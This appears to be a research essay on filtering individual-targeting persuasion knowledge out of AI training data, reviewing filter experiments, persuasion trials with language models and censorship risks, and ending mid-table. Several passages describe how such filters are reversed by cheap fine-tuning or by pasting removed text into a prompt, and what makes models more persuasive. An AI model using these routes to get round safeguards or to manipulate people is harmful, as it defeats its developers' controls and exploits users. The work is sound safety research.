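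Knowing how to talk to one person also differs from knowing which treatment suits which type of person. Project MATCH, the trial for which Miller and colleagues wrote the manual, was designed to test which patients with alcohol problems do best with which treatment. It compared the manual's four-session therapy with two longer treatments in 1,726 people. Patients improved substantially in all three groups, but few of the predicted matches appeared. Under the conclusion reading, the rule would remove the manual and keep these results.

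A validated questionnaire is easier to classify. Douglas Opel and colleagues developed the Parent Attitudes about Childhood Vaccines survey, whose 15 questions produce a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater hesitancy about vaccines. They validated it by comparing parents' scores with their children's later vaccination records. The children of high-scoring parents spent more time behind schedule.

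All three readings remove the questionnaire. The researchers measured individuals and concluded that a person's score predicts their behavior, and anyone could use the questions to assess a parent. But a score shows only how hesitant a parent is, not what would change the parent's mind. The 5C scale, which Cornelia Betsch and colleagues published in 2018, is more useful for finding that out because it separates five influences on vaccination, including distrust of vaccines and practical obstacles such as difficulty reaching a clinic.

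Health departments use the same questionnaires to study populations. If 2,000 parents in a district complete one, the share with high scores is a population-level finding. A system trained without the questionnaires could still read the survey results, but it would do poorly at designing new surveys or identifying poor questions in old ones.

### Tobacco companies' research on smokers

Lawsuits forced US tobacco companies to release internal documents, and many are now in a public archive at the University of California, San Francisco. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Company Quotes on Marketing to Kids* (2026) links to originals that anyone can read, so these documents could easily end up in training data.

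The documents contain a great deal of psychographic research. In 1994, Philip Morris divided women aged 18 to 24 into four market segments. The "Mavericks" valued independence and excitement and tended to smoke Marlboro, while the "Uptown Girls" cared about success and status and tended to smoke Virginia Slims. Brown & Williamson sold its Capri brand to women who wanted to escape from daily demands. A research firm working for the company found that ads with no woman in them let viewers imagine themselves in the scene.

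This knowledge did not guarantee sales. Lorillard designed its Satin brand for busy women who wanted time to themselves, and women in focus groups readily accepted the slogan "Spoil Yourself With Satin". But Satin's market share fell from 1.4 percent around its launch to 0.24 percent by autumn 1984.

Health researchers have studied the documents to oppose the companies. Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Why and How the Tobacco Industry Sells Cigarettes to Young Adults*, used about 200 of them to describe how the companies worked smoking into young adults' activities and social lives. That year, *Using tobacco-industry marketing research to design more effective tobacco-control campaigns* proposed turning the companies' methods against them. Pamela Ling told HealthDay in *Fight Fire With Fire, Smoking Foes Urged* (2002) that the industry has weak spots and that "public health advocates should exploit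 those weak spots more".

*Designing a tobacco counter-marketing campaign for African American youth* describes a team that identified five themes in tobacco companies' marketing and used them to plan its own campaign. In *Tobacco Industry Research on Smoking Cessation* (2004), Ling and Glantz searched the companies' research for ways to help young adults quit, because few organised programmes existed for that age group.

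Under the measurement reading, the rule removes the companies' research, which relied on surveys and focus groups. It is unclear whether it also removes the health researchers' analyses, which measured documents rather than people. Under the conclusion reading, the rule removes the companies' research because its conclusions are about which appeal suits which type of smoker, but keeps the analyses because their conclusions are about policy and campaigns. Under the use reading, the rule removes much of both, since the analyses repeat the companies' descriptions of the types of smoker and the appeals that suited them.

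Under the use reading, medicine would therefore lose material for anti-smoking campaigns and a good explanation of why partial advertising bans fail. For example, a ban on showing smokers would do little to stop a Capri ad with no people in it.

These documents also show a limit of the rule. The Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012) describes cigarettes and other tobacco as some of the most heavily marketed products. Tobacco companies studied individual smokers closely, but they used what they learned to write magazine ads for large groups of people, without needing to know who each reader was. Much of the harm came from mass persuasion, which the rule is not designed to prevent.

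### Where the readings disagree

The table gives each reading's verdict on the eight kinds of document.

| Document | Measurement reading | Conclusion reading | Use reading | What medicine would lose if it were removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday ad trial with group outcomes | Keep | Keep | Keep | Evidence that ads can change behaviour in an epidemic |
| Mexican vaccine campaigns | Keep | Keep | Keep; breakdown by age and sex is borderline | Evidence on which groups a campaign fails to reach |
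| Kenya and Nigeria experiment | Remove | No single verdict | Keep averages, remove targeting policy | Evidence on how to reduce the sharing of false health claims |
| HeartSteps trial | Remove | Keep | Keep average, remove models for personalising prompts | Knowledge of when prompts help inactive people |
| Meta-analysis of fear appeals | Keep | Keep | Keep averages; unclear on when fear works | Warnings about when frightening people fails |
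| Motivational interviewing manual | No verdict | Remove | Remove | Training for counsellors |
| Vaccine hesitancy questionnaire | Remove | Remove | Remove | Tools for surveying hesitancy |
| Tobacco companies' research and analyses of it | Remove research; unclear on analyses | Remove research, keep analyses | Remove much of both | Material for anti-smoking campaigns |

The readings fully agree only on the holiday ad trial and the questionnaire. The measurement reading performs worst because how researchers collected their data has little to do with how someone might use the result. It removes harmless averages whenever researchers followed individuals, and it does not cover a manual that could help a manipulator more than most trials could.

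The conclusion reading does better because it keeps averages, however researchers obtained them, and removes manuals and questionnaires. Its main weakness is that it misses useful details in an article whose main result is harmless. For example, a report on vaccine hesitancy in a district might conclude with an average but print the full questionnaire in an appendix.

The use reading works best because it matches the rule's purpose. It lets the developer remove the appendix, keep the average, and treat a psychographic segment the same way whether a tobacco company or a health researcher describes it. But it makes the rule less simple than it first appears, because the developer has to judge how much each passage would help a manipulator instead of sorting knowledge of populations from knowledge of individuals. Two careful people could easily disagree about the theory of fear appeals, and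 automatic classifiers add errors of their own.

### Articles that contain both kinds of knowledge

The use reading also requires developers to sort passages rather than whole articles, because many articles contain both kinds of knowledge. *Non-specific psychological distress, smoking status and smoking cessation* uses a US national survey to show that distressed smokers were more likely than others to try to quit but less likely to have quit for six months or more. These findings are about large groups, but the article also describes how tobacco companies used personality traits to design promotions, and suggests that distressed smokers may need more targeted help.

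A recent trial of exercise prompts combines the two kinds of knowledge even more closely. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed results from 7,711 of them. They randomly assigned people to receive no prompts, random prompts, prompts chosen using a questionnaire or prompts chosen by an algorithm that learned from users' behaviour.

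The questionnaire measured six possible barriers to exercise, such as poor planning or lack of social support, on a scale from 1 to 5, with lower scores meaning bigger barriers. The researchers subtracted each score from 5 and used the results to set how often each kind of prompt appeared. Suppose someone scored 1 for planning and 4 for everything else. Subtracting from 5 gives 4 for planning and 1 for each of the other five barriers, so about 4 in every 9 prompts would be about planning.

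In the first month, people who got prompts from the learning algorithm increased their daily steps by 296 more than people who got no prompts. In the second month, the difference was 210 steps, and the algorithm no longer had a statistically significant advantage over random prompts or prompts chosen by questionnaire. The questionnaire-based prompts did no better than random ones in either month.

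Under the use reading, a developer would keep these average effects and remove the questionnaire, its scoring and the rule for choosing prompts. But the finding that the questionnaire did no better than chance makes little sense without a description of how the researchers used it. A health department would want to know about that failure before paying for a similar programme, and the removed passages would help it understand what went wrong.

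## Applying the rule with a data filter

A language model's training data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer would need software to apply the population–individual rule. Experiments since 2025 have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from learning much about a whole subject, such as medicine or the biology of dangerous viruses. The population–individual rule is harder to apply because population-level findings and individual-targeting knowledge belong to the same subject.

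### The steps of a filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes a filter that screens training data for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers first built a keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers experts had already collected on the dangerous topics. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Software then searched about 410 million documents and approved those with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total. In tests, the list caught 98 percent of the target documents, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were targets.

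A trained classifier can check the flagged documents more carefully. The researchers trained a small language model on about 198,000 documents labelled as dangerous or harmless. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier gives each document a score from 0 to 1, and the filter removes any document above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.01 raised the share of documents removed from the last stage of training from 2 to 5 percent. The whole filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

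O'Brien and colleagues then trained new models from scratch, because it is hard to make a model forget what it has learned. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained every model on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so differences between the models would come from what the filter removed.

Finally, they tested what the models had lost. On questions about dangerous biology, the unfiltered model chose the right answer 36 percent of the time when it had to rate each answer separately. The most strictly filtered model scored 24 percent, about the same as guessing. When the models could compare the answers, they scored 43 and 35 percent, so some knowledge or skill at guessing remained. The average score on four tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 percent. This strict filter removed everything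 flagged by the keyword list alone. Adding the classifier kept some harmless text and slightly raised the general scores, but made the filter slightly less effective against dangerous knowledge.

### Filters for weapons and medicine

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained matched pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered examples. The filter lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, harmless science, mathematics, prose or code.

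The closest evidence on separating neighbouring subjects comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which tested whether a filter could remove medicine while keeping biology. The filter worked on single tokens as well as whole documents. To label examples, the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as references to health information. They then trained a small classifier to find medical tokens throughout the training data. One version of the filter left those tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and another replaced them with a placeholder.

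The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens removed from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and about as well in other subjects.

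Token filtering also removed less non-medical text. The document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. This matters for the population–individual rule because, under the use reading, the rule applies to passages instead of whole articles.

### Cutting within a subject

These filters remove text by topic, whereas the population–individual rule separates texts within a single topic. Words such as "catheter" are a good clue that a passage is medical. But suppose one article reports that "reminder letters raised attendance by 4 points" and another that "reminder letters raised attendance by 9 points among anxious patients". The sentences share nearly all their words, yet the first is a population-level finding and the second is matching knowledge. A keyword list could hardly tell them apart, and a classifier would have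 to recognise that the extra words let a reader match the message to the patient.

The medical experiment did not test this kind of separation. Its definition of medicine excluded psychology, public health, epidemiology and health policy, so the filter classed most of the text that the rule concerns as non-medical. The experiment does show that a filter can work even when the boundary between two subjects is blurred, as it is between medicine and biology.

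There appears to be no published test of a filter for persuasion knowledge, let alone one that keeps average effects and removes knowledge about individuals. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) examines a related question by comparing models after several stages of training, some of which add pairs of claims and arguments from a persuasion dataset. Adding examples can show whether practice makes a model more persuasive, but not whether removing research papers would make it less so.

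### Subject headings and study labels

Librarians and indexing software have already labelled many biomedical articles, which is an advantage over web pages. PubMed, a database run by the US National Library of Medicine, describes articles with a fixed vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings, which includes "Health Promotion", "Persuasive Communication" and "Motivational Interviewing". A developer could use these headings to find research on behaviour and leave papers on protein chemistry alone.

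The headings alone could not sort the articles, because they describe an article's subject and not its possible uses. "Persuasive Communication" fits both an analysis of the average effect of fear appeals and a study that matches messages to personalities. "Motivational Interviewing" fits both a counselling manual and a trial that reports only how many patients stopped drinking. Some articles have no headings, and copies elsewhere on the web usually lack them.

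PubMed also labels many articles by type, such as "Randomized Controlled Trial" or "Meta-Analysis". These labels indicate an article's possible uses no better than the measurement reading of the rule does, because even a trial that randomises whole towns can report which residents responded best. The label "Validation Study" is more promising because it covers many articles that introduce questionnaires. It also covers studies of blood tests and scanners, so a developer could combine it with headings about attitudes or personality to find questionnaires that help a reader assess a person.

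### Asking a classifier about use

A more direct approach is to apply the use reading by asking a language model whether each passage would help someone assess and influence a particular person.

This approach can fail even when the classifier does well in testing, as Chen and colleagues found. They wrote rules describing dangerous content and asked a large language model to flag documents that broke them. On test documents written by a language model, the large model had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a smaller classifier trained on labelled examples. F1 combines the share of targets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. But when the researchers added the large model as a second step after the smaller classifier, the filter did not reduce dangerous knowledge, and scores on the dangerous questions rose slightly.

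Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed from the artificial test documents, or that their concept of harm was too subtle to convey in written instructions. Both problems would probably be worse for this rule. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in almost any setting, while advice on drawing out a person's reasons for changing can help either a counsellor or a swindler.

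It would therefore be safer to train a classifier on real passages labelled by experts in health communication and in manipulation. The experts could label the same passages separately, and the developer could check how often they agreed before training the classifier. If they often disagreed, a classifier could not resolve the disagreement. Expert labels are also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that the collection of papers and questions on dangerous subjects they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

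### How errors add up

Even an accurate classifier can remove many harmless articles when its targets are rare. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 biomedical articles contain individual-targeting knowledge, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other articles (its false-alarm rate). It would flag 4,500 targets (0.90 × 5,000) and 9,950 other articles (0.01 × 995,000), so only about 31 percent of the articles it removed would be targets.

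A first sort by topic would help. Suppose subject headings pick out 50,000 articles on health behaviour, including 4,900 of the targets, and the developer runs the classifier only on those. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag just 451 articles. But the harmless articles in this group are the ones that most resemble the targets, so a rate of 10 percent is more realistic. The results would then be:

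| | No first sort | First sort by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Articles the classifier reads | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Targets removed | 4,500 | 4,410 |
| Targets missed | 500 | 590 |
| Other articles removed | 9,950 | 4,510 |
| Share of removed articles that are targets | 31% | 49% |

The sort more than halves the number of harmless articles lost, but it misses 90 more targets. The remaining 4,510 false alarms are all articles on health behaviour, the kind the rule is meant to protect, and they make up a tenth of the harmless research on that subject. Removing passages instead of whole articles would reduce the loss, because a false alarm might remove only a paragraph and leave the main result intact.

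Even a few missed targets may matter, because researchers repeat one another's findings. If five articles report the same finding and the filter has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. A popular finding might appear in dozens of reviews and textbooks. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

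A developer could lower the threshold to catch more of the text the filter is meant to remove. In the medical experiments, removing more text worked better with larger models, because they could learn the permitted subjects from what remained. But heavier filtering also made the models worse at those subjects. This may do more harm in health communication than in biology, which has a vast literature, because there may be only a few good trials of a particular kind of vaccine campaign.

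### Undoing a filter

Someone who controls a filtered model can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training did.

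That resistance looks weaker when measured in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing, provided the attacker already had suitable text. Their own test used models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins and had little effect on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

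Gathering the text may be an attacker's main difficulty in dangerous biology, but much of the text on persuasion is in public journals, and good search terms would find a great deal of it. An operator who wanted to sway the public could probably afford both the text and the computing. The filter would be more useful against a system that had no chance to retrain itself, or against users who could talk to a model but not change its parameters.

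Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the removal last longer. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of the removed documents to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model that had only been through the filter. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 300 articles, at roughly 7,000 tokens each.

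Suppression of this kind would be risky for the population–individual rule. In the largest model, it damaged biology somewhat more than filtering alone did, though far less than it damaged medicine. The text this rule keeps is even closer to the text it removes than biology is to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also point out that a classifier error can harm the model in two ways. If the classifier wrongly flags a trial of reminder letters, the model loses the chance to learn from it and may also be trained in a way that makes it worse at predicting similar trials.

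Fine-tuning may not be necessary, because someone can include the missing text in a request. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about dangerous biology, and the models did well. An operator could likewise paste in a counselling manual or a questionnaire with its scoring key. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal handling of dangerous text, kept models from benefiting from the biology passages, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

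### Learning from the text that remains

A filter for biomedical articles would leave many other sources of knowledge about people. Novels describe characters who work out what others want and use it against them. Marketing guides explain how to write for cautious or status-conscious buyers, and salespeople trade advice on forums about how to handle a reluctant customer. Even ordinary conversations show how people respond to flattery, guilt and reassurance.

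A developer could filter these sources too, but the targets would be harder to define and the losses much greater. A filter couldn't sensibly remove every scene in which one character persuades another. A scientific AI could train on less fiction and marketing than a general chatbot, but it would still need plenty of ordinary text to understand requests written in everyday language.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filters work well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and poorly for broad tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust to attempts to provoke bad behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested removing text about AI to improve a model's behaviour. The gains beyond those from adding good examples were only marginal and did not justify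 the complexity and the risk of losing useful data.

Some individual-targeting knowledge is precise, such as the scoring key for a vaccine hesitancy survey or the finding that a particular message works better on people who drink to cope. A model that never saw these would have trouble reconstructing them. But the general skill of noticing that someone is anxious and choosing words to suit them is spread across nearly everything people write.

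There is some evidence that a model cannot easily understand what people mean without also being able to work out what they think. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, and pragmatic reasoning, the ability to understand what people mean beyond their literal words. The researchers identified the parts of language models most involved in theory of mind, disabled them and measured the effect on both abilities. Their results suggest that the two may share internal representations. If so, a model that can tell that "it's cold in here" is a request to close the window already has some of what it needs to infer what a particular person believes or wants.

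The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues are a more distant comparison and may be a poor guide to psychology, but they show that permitted data can make up for some of what a filter removes. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, it closed 63 percent of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations on one set of tests and 33 percent on another. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind. The models did not readily learn about one viral family from others, which is encouraging for filters that remove specific knowledge.

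Applying the rule would therefore most likely produce a model that lacks knowledge of particular questionnaires and research findings but can still guess what sort of person it is dealing with. Some of those guesses would be less reliable than published knowledge, though others might be nearly as good.

### An experiment to test the rule

Researchers could measure the rule's effect by training matched models that differ only in their data. At least four would be useful:

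- a model trained on all the data
- a model trained on data filtered by the population–individual rule
- a model trained on data from which the researchers had removed the same amount of health-behaviour text at random
- a model trained without any research on health behaviour

The random removal would show whether the rule's effect came from what it removed or only from how much. The model without behavioural research would show whether keeping population-level findings was worth the effort. All four models should train on the same number of tokens. Filtering should begin at the start of training, because *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that it was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through. Researchers should also train each model several times from different random starting points, to avoid mistaking chance for an effect of the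 filter.

The models would first answer questions about biology, average effects, and which messages suit which people. If the filter worked, the rule-filtered model would do worse mainly on the last group. Health officials could then rate each model's plans for a vaccination campaign without knowing which model wrote them. These tests would be fairly cheap, but they would not show whether the filter had made the model less able to influence someone.

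That would require human participants. After giving their consent, people could talk to a model that tried to persuade them to do something harmless, such as donate part of a small payment to charity. The researchers would randomly assign each person to a model, and also randomly decide whether the model received that person's answers to a short questionnaire. The filter's effect on targeting would be:

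(U₁ − U₀) − (F₁ − F₀)

U is the share of people the unfiltered model persuades, and F is the share the filtered model persuades. The subscript 1 means the model received the answers, and 0 means it did not. Suppose the unfiltered model persuades 12 percent of people with the answers and 10 percent without them, while the filtered model persuades 10.5 percent with them and 10 percent without. The filter has reduced the benefit of having the answers from 2 percentage points to 0.5, a difference of 1.5 points.

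To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 13,000 people in each of the four groups, or more than 50,000 in all. Measuring how much each person donated, or giving each person several tasks, could reduce that number. The models would also have to be good enough at conversation to persuade people. The computing contract for all of O'Brien and colleagues' pre-training runs came to $476,000, even though they did not train their models to chat.

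Repeating the experiment with the filtered-out research pasted into the model's instructions would show how easily an operator could get around the filter. If the pasted text restored the full benefit of having information about the person, the rule would offer little protection against anyone who can obtain the research. If the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered one even without the pasted text, the ability probably came from elsewhere in the training data.

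### The same tools in a censor's hands

A filter that removes knowledge of manipulation could also remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make AI systems safe are equally suited to censorship, because the methods don't determine what counts as harmful. They consider filtering data before training the most thorough of these methods.

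This is already happening to some extent. Ball and Hackemann cite a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and build lists of keywords that violate official values. Some Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because state censors have already filtered the Chinese text available for training.

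The population–individual rule could make this worse by encouraging more precise filters. Removing every document about a protest leaves an obvious gap, but a filter that removed only some of them could keep the official account and drop the witnesses' complaints. The rule might also protect powerful companies by accident. For example, the use reading would remove parts of the research on how tobacco companies appealed to smokers, which the public has good reason to know about.

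One reply is that censors have easier methods. Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch, which takes a lot of expertise and computing power, while changing a chatbot's hidden instructions costs almost nothing. A government can also block a foreign model or stop its answers as they appear. Research on filters therefore adds to a censor's options without creating the ability to censor. This reply weakens as filters get cheaper, and it offers little reassurance where governments can already order companies to train new models.

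It would be better to limit how developers use filters. The rule would apply to a scientific AI, and anyone could still read the articles in journals and libraries. Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop, but they recommend that developers disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and that people have a choice of competing models. A developer following the rule could publish its written standard, its error rates and the number of articles removed under each subject heading.

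Publishing the full list of removed passages is more difficult. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed as a precaution, but withholding it makes it harder for outsiders to check the filter for political or commercial bias. Individual-targeting knowledge is less dangerous than the text they removed and is mostly public already, so there is less reason to keep the list secret. But a complete list would give an operator a ready-made set of documents for fine-tuning. The developer could instead give the list to auditors and let researchers ask whether the filter had removed their own articles.

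## Does knowing the person make AI more persuasive

No study has directly tested the population–individual rule, so the best available evidence comes from trials in which a language model tries to persuade people with or without information about them. If learning someone's age, politics and values makes a model no more persuasive, then knowing how to exploit those details is of little use to a manipulator, and removing that knowledge would do little to protect people. The more the details help, the more harmful knowledge there is for the rule to remove.

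### The largest trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one issue and explained their view in writing. They then discussed the issue with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated the statements again afterwards, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

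The researchers randomly decided whether a model received information about the participant, and they tried three ways of using it. The simplest was to add the participant's first rating and written explanation to the model's instructions. The second was to fine-tune models on highly persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third was to train a separate model to choose between possible replies using all this information.

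Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. With so many participants, the gain is fairly certain to be real, but it is only about a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation.

### What mattered more than personal details

Other changes increased persuasion much more. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. Telling a model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, a 27 percent increase and more than five times the gain from personalisation.

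Some instructions that told the model to pay attention to the person made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did. These included "moral reframing", which means fitting an argument to the audience's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which means drawing out people's views and listening to them before arguing. Both resemble the individual-targeting knowledge that the rule would remove. A nine-minute conversation may be too short for deep canvassing to work.

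The team also trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one. This increased persuasion by 2.32 points in open-weight models. A small open-weight model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI. In commercial models, the reward model added only about 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less. Larger models were also more persuasive, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

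Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between conditions to the amount of information in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a rise of 0.30 points. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other features of the fact-heavy conversations may also have contributed.

When the models gave more information, they also made more errors. When one version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to supply facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent facts brought no significant gain. But a model can still mislead people it knows nothing about by persuading them with false statistics.

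An instruction to supply facts does not make every newer model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people and found no overall advantage from the instruction. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and lowered that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The amount of information may therefore matter less than the earlier experiments suggested. The models were highly persuasive with or without the instruction. In one experiment, they raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper college tuition by about 20 points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

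### One good message for everyone

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared personalised messages with a single strong message in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four issues, including digital privacy and support for NATO. Some participants read a message tailored to their own characteristics, some read one tailored to the wrong characteristics, and others read the best message GPT-4 could write without any information about them.

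The correctly tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.83 points, the generic ones by 6.20 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the correctly tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant, so tailoring may not have made the messages less persuasive, but there was no sign that it made them more persuasive. Telling GPT-4 more of a person's characteristics, up to nine, made no clear difference.

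The results on NATO suggest that GPT-4 could, to some extent, match arguments to people, since correctly tailored messages gained 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones only 0.96. But the generic message gained 8.37. On digital privacy, correctly tailored messages did no better than wrongly tailored ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may also have represented particular groups' views inaccurately, or may have reduced each group to its most common opinion and written messages that sounded stereotyped. If GPT-4's limits were the cause, the same information might increase later models' persuasiveness more.

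*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes two US experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. Participants read a generic message, read a message customised to their background and views, or had a six-turn conversation with a model that knew their background. All three shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

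Another group talked to a model that used motivational interviewing, the counselling method whose manual the rule would remove. This was often the least persuasive approach, and it had no significant effect on views about immigration. It may work poorly on people who see no reason to change their politics.

These experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches. They would probably have missed a gain of 0.43, so their results are consistent with those of the much larger trial.

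### Trials in which personal details helped

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) returned to the personality matching that Matz had earlier tested on Facebook. In their first study, a language model wrote pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants said which ad in each pair they found more effective. Those who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness tended to favour the ad written for people like them, but agreeableness showed no such pattern. In a second study with 471 people, the preferences largely persisted even when participants knew that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities.

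In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had language models rewrite political ads to suit people high or low in openness. Participants rated each ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. Ratings of the ads that ChatGPT rewrote fell by 0.03 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader. The effect was even smaller for an older model, GPT-3, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

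Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. They estimate that matching ads to personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, they count anyone who rates an ad above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, whether or not that person's opinion changes.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another person live for about ten minutes, and measured their opinions before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

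In the study's best-known result, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 percent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If two debaters were equally likely to be more persuasive, the odds would be 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 1.812 to 1, a probability of about 64 percent (1.812 / 2.812).

That figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to human debaters without it, so it combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* is one of the papers that cite it as the effect of personalisation alone. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 percent compared with human debaters, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so personal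 information raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 percent. By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the information would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60 percent of the time.

This gain is large but uncertain. The estimate comes from 150 debates with the information and 150 without, and the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04). Effects that reach significance in small trials are often overestimates. Human debaters did slightly worse when they had the information, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

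Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations of real money. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They could keep a bonus of 10 cents or divide it among the charities. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a very different person. People wrote half of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

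In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, personalised posts received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus and generic ones 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, so better AI writing can't explain the change. The human writers were new, and they wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves, which may have helped. The difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

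### Why the results disagree

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict because researchers have personalised messages in different ways. The trials also differ in what they compared personalised messages with and in how they measured success:

| Trial | Personalised messages compared with | Measure | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
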